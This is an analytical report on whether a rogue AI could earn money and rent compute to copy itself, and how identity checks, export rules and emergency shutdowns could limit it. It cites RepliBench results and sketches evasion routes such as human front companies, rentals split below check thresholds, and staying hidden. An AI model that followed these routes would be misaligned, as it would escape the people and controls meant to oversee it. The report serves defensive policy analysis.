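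Automating the purchase may be fairly easy. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents software that rents servers and copies itself onto them after a person starts the first one. Its developers tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace. Such tests can show that the software places orders correctly, but not whether real sellers would become suspicious or anyone would pay for its services.

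### What RepliBench found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) appears to have publicly tested more of these steps than anyone else. AISI's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, divides self-replication into four stages: getting the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. Its 20 groups of tasks range from signing up for a cloud account to controlling a network of machines. AISI simulated outside services where it could.

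In 15 of the 20 task groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would meet it. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the best model met it in nine groups. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

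The tested models failed completely at the know-your-customer (KYC) task, which required them to fool a simple identity check with a made-up identity card and a matching selfie. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help. But it expected scores on this task to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after the test.

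AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by summer 2025, two models had achieved success rates above 60% on 11 of the 20 groups, compared with less than 5% for the best model from early 2023. The top models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. This suggests that a rogue AI would be more likely to fail after paying for a server than before, which counts against money being the binding constraint. However, models could do well on average at obtaining money and still fail identity checks.

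A model that usually succeeds at each stage could still usually fail overall. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would have only a 13% chance of completing all four in a row. It would also have to remain undetected. AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real ones, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to.

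The results for each stage come from the third quarter of 2025, and models have improved a good deal since then. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, says that models still can't copy themselves onto outside infrastructure and that identity checks are a particular difficulty. But it bases this on the original RepliBench results, so it doesn't show that newer models have the same difficulty.

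### Whether an unreliable worker can pay its way

A sceptical economic argument says that AI agents fail too often on long tasks to support themselves. It starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's chance of failing stays the same throughout a task, so its chance of success halves with each further horizon's worth of work. A later analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk of failure may fall as the work goes on. This gives the formula

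P = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

where P is the chance of success, t the length of the task and T the time horizon. The exponent κ (kappa) describes how the risk of failure changes. It is 1 if the risk stays constant and lower if the risk falls as the work goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

A forecast from February 2026 used a κ of 0.7 and a horizon of five hours. For a task that would take a person a 40-hour week, t/T (the task's length divided by the horizon) is 8. Since 8^0.7 is about 4.29, the chance of success is 0.5^4.29, or about 5%.

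In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for a newer model. With a 16-hour horizon, t/T is 2.5, and 2.5^0.7 is about 1.90, so the chance of success is 0.5^1.90, or about 27%. The true chance could be higher, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

The forecast assumed that each hour's worth of human work would cost an agent $17.60 in computing, so one attempt at the 40-hour task would cost $704. With a 5% chance of success, the agent would need about 20 attempts on average, costing about $13,700 in total. With a 27% chance, it would need fewer than four, costing about $2,600. A person charging $150 an hour would cost $6,000 for the same task. Paying someone to check each of the agent's attempts would raise the $2,600 to about $7,100, more than the person would charge. A rogue AI could save money by checking its own work, but its customers would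 then find more of the mistakes.

The longer horizon also brings forward the forecast's dates. The forecast assumed that horizons would double every seven months, which would have brought them to 16 hours in late January 2027, about eight months after METR's result. At that rate, agents would have reached an even chance of completing a month-long plan (160 hours of work) by January 2029. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the same doubling rate gives April 2028. If the horizon doubles every four months, a rate that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* attributes to METR, the date is June 2027.

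A rogue AI may not need a 50% chance of success on each attempt, because it can try again. The forecast treated starting a freelance business as a 160-hour plan. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in one attempt, but a 27% chance of starting at least one business in ten attempts. The 27% figure assumes that the attempts fail independently, but one weakness, such as an inability to pass identity checks, could cause all ten to fail.

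METR's time horizon may also be a poor measure of how well an AI could run a business. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers, whereas a freelancer has to find customers, work out what they want and deal with complaints. The estimates of κ come from few models and are very uncertain.

### When a copy earns more than it costs

The forecast estimated that an agent working with an AI checker could eventually earn $2 million to $3 million a year, enough to run five to eight copies on 16 chips each at $2.74 per chip-hour. But it assumed that customers would pay about $6,000 for a week's work, as they would for a person. Lawful companies can sell the same kind of AI work with contracts, refunds and a real name, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of the computing. A rogue AI would therefore struggle to make much profit from honest work unless it was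 better than the models already on sale. It might earn more from fraud or other work that lawful AI services refuse.

Whether a rogue AI could grow depends on how much each extra copy earns. Suppose a copy costs $384,000 a year to run and brings in $400,000 after launderers have taken their share. At a surplus of $16,000 a year, it would take 24 years to save enough to run a second copy for one year. If authorities seized 5% of that income, the copy would be left with $380,000, which is less than it costs to run.

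If it instead earned $800,000, it could save a second copy's yearly rent in about 11 months. Losing 5% would delay this by less than two months. Financial controls could therefore stop a rogue AI from growing without cutting off all its money, but only if its profits were already small.

These controls would have more trouble stopping a single copy of the AI. Suppose one copy earns $2 million a year from crime, pays launderers 26% and has no savings. In the model of usable funds, authorities would have to intercept about 74% of its income before it could no longer pay $384,000 a year in rent. The highest estimate of the share they intercept of criminal money in general is 1.1%.

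### Weights as something to sell

A rogue AI that had copied its own weights out of a company would already hold something valuable. A rival company might pay a great deal for a model that would be very expensive to develop. Similarly, an employee who leaves a hedge fund with its secret trading methods may be worth far more to a competitor than his bank balance suggests.

An often-discussed version of this argument assumes that a company has spent $1 trillion on a model and that being the only seller is worth one to three times that. If competition halves the profits and a rival expects 10% to 50% of the market, the weights are worth $50 billion to $750 billion to the rival. Even a tiny fraction of that amount would pay for thousands of copies.

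Critics point out that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, because the two can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the model. A lawful buyer could also be sued for using stolen property and might not trust a product that had escaped from its owner. Once a buyer had the weights, it could copy them for free, so the AI might never make a second sale.

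The AI's weights would also lose value quickly. AISI reports that the best openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025, so a company that could wait that long might get something similar for free. If the rogue AI were itself openly available, its weights would be worth nothing.

A buyer could pay the AI with servers instead of money, so there would be no transfer of money for a bank to examine. But the AI would then depend on the buyer, who could switch it off and might gain so much power over it that it would no longer be a rogue AI in the sense used here.

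Other critics argue that counting an AI's assets misses the main danger, because a very capable AI could sabotage its opponents or persuade people to use their own resources on its behalf. If they are right, a rogue AI might do great damage with very little money.

### What might run out before the money

The supply of chips could limit a rogue AI even if it had plenty of money. In December 2026, Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported that chip rents had risen by 20% to 70% in a year. Some customers were signing three-year contracts or ordering chips in advance to guard against shortages. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, so demand seems to have grown even faster. A customer with a false name and no credit history would struggle to get a three-year contract, and would have to rely on the smaller supply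 that firms rent out without identity checks.

Higher rents also make money a tighter constraint. If the rent for 16 chips rose by half, from $384,000 to $576,000, some profitable copies would start losing money.

Staying hidden also becomes harder as the number of copies grows. One copy's rent is about $32,000 a month, which a start-up might easily pay. If each copy had a 1% chance of being discovered in any month, a single copy would have an 89% chance of surviving for a year, but a group of 1,000 would lose about ten copies in the first month. Each discovery could give investigators a server to examine and payments to trace, making the next discovery more likely. If the copies avoided this by having no contact with each other, sharing money would be harder.

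Unreliability could stop a rogue AI at any size, since even a well-funded copy can lose its server by forgetting to renew a lease or mishandling a provider's question. But developers are working to make their models more reliable for ordinary customers, so this limit is likely to weaken without any effort by the rogue AI.

One human helper could remove several of these obstacles by opening an account, passing an identity check or signing a lease. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who designed RepliBench, concluded that AI models could soon become able to self-replicate, either through progress on the remaining tasks or with human help. The helper might sympathise with the AI, want the money, or believe they are working for an ordinary person. The AI would then depend on someone whom the police could question and whose bank account they could freeze.

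## Identity and payment controls as limits on a rogue AI

A rogue AI could get money from thousands of victims or customers, but only a limited number of companies could rent it thousands of chips. Controls on the sellers of computing power are therefore more promising than controls on the AI's income. Authorities would need the sellers to find out who was paying and refuse anyone they couldn't identify, but wouldn't have to catch the money while the AI was earning it.

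### Whether sellers could refuse

Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an AI able to copy itself and avoid detection might soon be impossible to remove. The post led to a debate on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write. One participant thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. A larger group of copies would also be easier to detect.

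Others doubted that these controls could limit a rogue AI, because governments would have to control everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100 chips. Such servers were available worldwide, and an AI could recruit people to buy them or to set up a start-up as a front. One person had recently rented three of them without an identity check, and their 24 chips would be more than enough to run one copy of a model with a trillion parameters.

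The two sides disagreed less than it might seem. The doubters accepted that governments could probably deny rogue AIs access to most of the chip supply, but they didn't expect governments to find and shut down every copy.

Whether keeping a rogue AI small is enough depends on how dangerous a small one would be. One reader of Segerie's post argued that a rogue AI would have to hide from the authorities while improving as fast as the leading laboratories' models, with far less computing power. If so, keeping it small might make it fall behind. Others replied that it might steal the laboratories' progress, or overtake them if they slowed down for safety.

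Denial works best against an actor that needs a lot of something it can't easily replace, from suppliers that can and do refuse to provide it. A single copy of the AI on 16 chips would need too little computing power to stand out, but 1,000 copies or a training run on 10,000 chips would need a lot. The AI has no substitute for computing power, although it could switch sellers or might steal computing power instead of renting it. Cloud companies are well able to refuse because they can switch off a server even after the customer has paid, while someone who has sold a second-hand server to the AI's human helper can't switch it off.

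It is less clear that the sellers would refuse. A company that rents out chips wants to keep them in use, and it would have to check who its customers were before it could turn the AI away. Enough of its competitors would have to do the same, or the AI could rent elsewhere.

### American rules on rented computing power

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing. It would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the beneficial owners of companies. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

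The proposal was based partly on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and partly on a 2023 order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final version.

Later measures have focused on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

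The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that a companion bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee in March, and there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since. The Act would restrict rentals only once the department decided which chips, customers and uses needed a licence.

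A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies tell the department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Reporting would be voluntary, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The Commerce Department did not wait for either bill and announced an interim final rule on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, although the public had until January to comment. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes its main aim as stopping companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries. The restrictions cover Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

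Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure the department uses to rate chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. Renting that many at $2.74 per chip-hour would cost about $18 million a year.

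Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires a supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the department presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Data centres can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked sites.

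The rule can apply to chips a data centre already has. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the data centre itself needs permission if it later starts using them to provide the restricted service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that data centres already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule doesn't define "significant volume".

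The supplier may also have to know about its customers' customers. Suppose a Chinese company hires a Singaporean firm to train a model, and the Singaporean firm rents chips in Malaysia. The data centre's customer is the Singaporean firm, but the supplier may still need a licence if it knows the training is for the Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some data centres will have to change their contracts to get this information.

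The American government can't easily supervise every data centre in Malaysia, but it can require the companies that supply the chips to question their customers. Correspondent banks rely on other banks' customer checks in much the same way.

### What the rules would catch of a rogue AI

The current rules would catch very little. Under the November rule, suppliers and data centres look for customers with ties to a restricted country, and a rogue AI need not have any. If a human helper registered a company in Ireland for the AI, the data centre could honestly report that its customer had no such ties.

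The AI could also stay below the limit. Even if its front company were Chinese, it could run 46 copies on 16 chips each without reaching 750 chips. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't seem to apply to a server that has never left the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act might not cover a rogue AI. It applies to access by a "foreign person" who is in a different place from the chips, but a rogue AI isn't clearly a person in law, and it might be running on the same chips it was using. The department could still act against a foreign helper who rented the chips on the AI's behalf.

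The January 2024 proposal would have come closer to limiting a rogue AI, because it called for identity checks on rentals of any size. But it covered only foreign customers. A foreign helper could have falsely claimed to be American, and the cloud company would have found out only by checking carefully.

The November rule might still help indirectly. An overseas data centre that can't describe its customer checks may now have trouble buying chips, so it has a reason to start checking. Governments could later use the same pressure for another purpose by requiring chip suppliers to ask whether a data centre verifies all its large customers. A data centre that needed no new chips would have less reason to comply, and the pressure wouldn't affect people who rent out their own gaming computers.

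### "Know your agent" schemes

When a bank checks a person's identity online, it usually compares a passport or driving licence with a photograph or short video of the applicant. The check assumes that the customer has one face and one date of birth, that a government can vouch for both, and that a court could punish the customer for lying. If the customer is a company, the bank looks for the person who owns or controls it.

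To pass an identity check, an AI system would have to invent a person, steal someone's identity or find someone willing to lend theirs. In RepliBench, models failed to pass a simple identity check with invented documents, though AISI expected them to improve. Better checks can make invented and stolen identities harder to use, but they do much less to stop a willing lender, because the lender's document and face are both genuine.

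Sellers can't refuse every AI agent either, since many people now want agents to shop for them. "Know your agent" schemes are meant to let a seller accept an agent acting for a real customer. Google, Visa and Mastercard all announced systems for payments by agents in 2025. The designs differ, but such schemes can tie an agent to the company that operates it, the person who authorised it, a limit on what it may buy, and a secret key that identifies it.

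Suppose Dana wants an agent to buy her running shoes for no more than £150. She approves a digital permission that names the agent and the limit. The agent uses its key to prove to the shop that it is the agent she named, and the shop or card company checks the permission before taking the money. If the agent tries to rent a server instead, the payment should fail.

If a stranger pays Dana £500 a month to approve an agent that rents servers, and she doesn't know that the stranger is a rogue AI, every check still succeeds. The scheme can show that Dana gave permission, but not that she understands or controls what the agent is doing. Christina Chapman played a similar role for the North Korean IT workers.

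Borrowing Dana's identity still creates risks for the AI. If the rent is $32,000 a month and Dana earns $3,000, her bank should wonder where the money comes from. If investigators become suspicious, they can question her and cancel every permission she has given. To get hundreds of accounts, an AI might need hundreds of people like Dana, any of whom could go to the police.

The schemes also work only if sellers require them. An agent that can use an ordinary website might pose as a human customer. To limit a rogue AI, cloud companies would have to verify both declared agents and customers who appear to be human, at least for large rentals.

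### The Cato Institute's objections

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes broad know-your-customer rules for AI. It identifies eight premises behind such rules and disputes all but one, that Americans are generally free to trade and keep their own records. Its main example is an AI laboratory that has to question a business customer about the customer's cybersecurity work, so some of its objections apply less well to companies that rent out chips.

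Supporters of a rule have to say which transactions are risky enough to need it. Cato doubts that anyone could separate dangerous cybersecurity work from routine work, and expects companies to avoid the field if the checks are too broad. Chip rentals are easier to define because a rule can set a limit on the number of chips. But a limit high enough to exempt most start-ups would also exempt a rogue AI renting only enough chips to run a single copy of itself.

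Supporters also have to show that milder measures aren't enough. Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger computer security. Stronger security would help against an AI that steals money or computing power. Heavier penalties might deter the AI's human helpers, but they may do little to deter the AI itself, because it can't be imprisoned.

Cato then questions whether knowing more about customers leads to timely enforcement. It says that in one year American bank-reporting rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, but only 275 investigations by the tax authorities, or about one for every 100,000 reports. That count leaves out investigations by other agencies, and Nazzari and Reuter's evidence on the reports' value to investigators was more favourable. It also leaves out the customers whom banks turned away, and such refusals would matter most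 with a rogue AI.

Detection is a harder problem to solve. Cato gives the hypothetical example of a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang typing the same request into a model. A cloud company would have similar trouble telling a rogue AI's work from a start-up's. Cato also points out that people avoid US reports on cash transactions above $10,000 by making smaller deposits, and that AI users could spread their work across accounts and providers.

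Copies of a rogue AI could fairly easily split their rentals among accounts to avoid identity checks. If sellers checked identities only for rentals of more than 64 chips, 1,000 copies on 16 chips each would fit into 250 unchecked accounts. Splitting a training run would be much harder, because its chips need fast connections to each other. So Cato's objection is a good one against checks meant to stop small copies, but weaker against checks meant to stop large training runs.

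Cato also worries that a laboratory that kept descriptions of its customers' security work would hold a list of their weak points, which hackers could steal. A chip seller, by contrast, would need to know who its customer was and how many chips the customer rented, but not what the customer typed. Copies of passports are still sensitive, especially if companies, like banks, have to keep records for five years.

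Finally, Cato doubts that detection would lead to enforcement, or that enforcement would serve the public. Many suspects live abroad, and agencies with few staff might pursue start-ups as easier targets. Arrests matter less for a rogue AI, since a cloud company can switch off a server without going to court. The burden on small companies is still a drawback, though. Cloud companies might also start de-risking, as banks have, and drop honest customers who are difficult to verify.

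Cato does accept identity checks in one case, when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. With so few partners, the checks would cost little and catch few people by mistake.

### How much time denial buys

Even well-designed checks may weaken over time. In Sytsma's model, after a leading laboratory demonstrates a dangerous AI capability, better chips, more efficient software and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce, so more people and organisations find it worth having. Governments would then have more actors to watch every year, even if their controls stayed the same.

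Sytsma concludes that export controls and cloud access rules gain time. If, for illustration, the cost of a capability halves every year, a control that doubles the cost delays each actor by one year. Under the same assumption, a control that raises the cost by 40%, roughly the premium Chinese buyers paid in the two reported chip-smuggling deals, delays each actor by about six months.

Cheaper enforcement can keep up with a growing number of actors for longer. Suppose ten actors can afford the capability now, their number doubles every year, and a government has $100 million a year to watch them. If watching each one costs $1 million, the budget falls short after four years, when there are 160 actors. If it costs $100,000, the budget is enough until the seventh year. This fits Sytsma's advice to invest in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Checks by a handful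 of chip suppliers might fit that description, but separate investigations of every small cloud customer would not.

In Sytsma's model, falling costs don't guarantee that the controls fail, because failure also depends on things that policy can influence. But he doesn't expect controls on AI models to last forever. He recommends using the time they provide to build defences and to control the other things someone needs to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which could stay scarce even after the AI becomes cheap.

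The same reasoning applies to a rogue AI trying to keep running. If better software let it run on two chips instead of 16, it could use many more of the world's computers, including ones whose owners never check identities. Customer checks would then limit it less, even if every large cloud company carried them out perfectly.

### Cutting off infrastructure in an emergency

If a rogue AI were already causing a catastrophe, governments might not have time to trace its payments. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes denying it the infrastructure it depends on. He lists at least five of these "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He thinks an advanced AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough for it to operate in one region.

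An AI that had taken over a data centre and its power supply would no longer need to pay rent, so freezing its bank account wouldn't stop it.

Gruetzemacher proposes that governments escalate through three classes of response to an AI that is deliberately resisting human control. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes several countries acting together to shut down parts of networks and deny access to computing infrastructure. The most severe involves shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, and he would accept catastrophic damage from this only to prevent a worse outcome.

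Such measures would hurt far more people than sanctions or de-risking do. Segerie warned that a long enough internet shutdown would leave cities without food, because so much of the world's logistics depends on the internet. He also thought a copy of the AI could lie dormant on someone's computer until the connection returned. Gruetzemacher likewise expects that containment would only interrupt the AI, and that governments would have to remove the remaining copies before restoring normal service.

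He therefore wants countries to prepare by protecting supplies of food, medicine and power. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the population could get through it.

Identity records could also make the harshest measures less likely. If investigators could quickly find out which accounts the AI's helpers had opened, they might shut down only a few hundred servers. Without such records, they might have to choose between shutting down whole data centres and letting the AI keep running.

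### Letting AI systems own property

Resource denial is meant to keep money away from a dangerous AI, but some people propose giving AI systems lawful ways to have it. In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. Otherwise, they suggested, humans and AI systems might each have reason to attack first, even though both would do better in peace. An AI that could trade and keep its earnings would have a reason to remain peaceful.

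An AI with money in a bank account would also have something to lose. Suppose an AI with no property considers a fraud that would bring in $300,000, with a 50% chance of being caught first and getting nothing. The fraud is worth $150,000 to it on average. If the AI instead had $1 million in a bank account, which a court would confiscate after catching it, it would lose $350,000 on average, so an AI that cares about money should not commit the fraud.

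This is deterrence, which depends on a different kind of control from denial. It works only if the AI cares about keeping its property and a court can seize that property. An AI with its savings in an unhosted wallet could commit the fraud and keep both the savings and the proceeds. The authorities would therefore be better off if the AI kept its savings in a lawful bank account, which the bank could monitor and freeze.

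Letting AI systems lawfully own property might make some of them less likely to go rogue. It would probably do less to bring back a system that had already escaped, unless the authorities could credibly promise not to shut it down or take its property.

Property would also give the AI resources for other plans. The $1 million that deters the fraud could rent 16 chips for more than two and a half years. A bank could require a human's approval before the AI spent its money on computing power, but the AI would then have less reason to fear losing the account.
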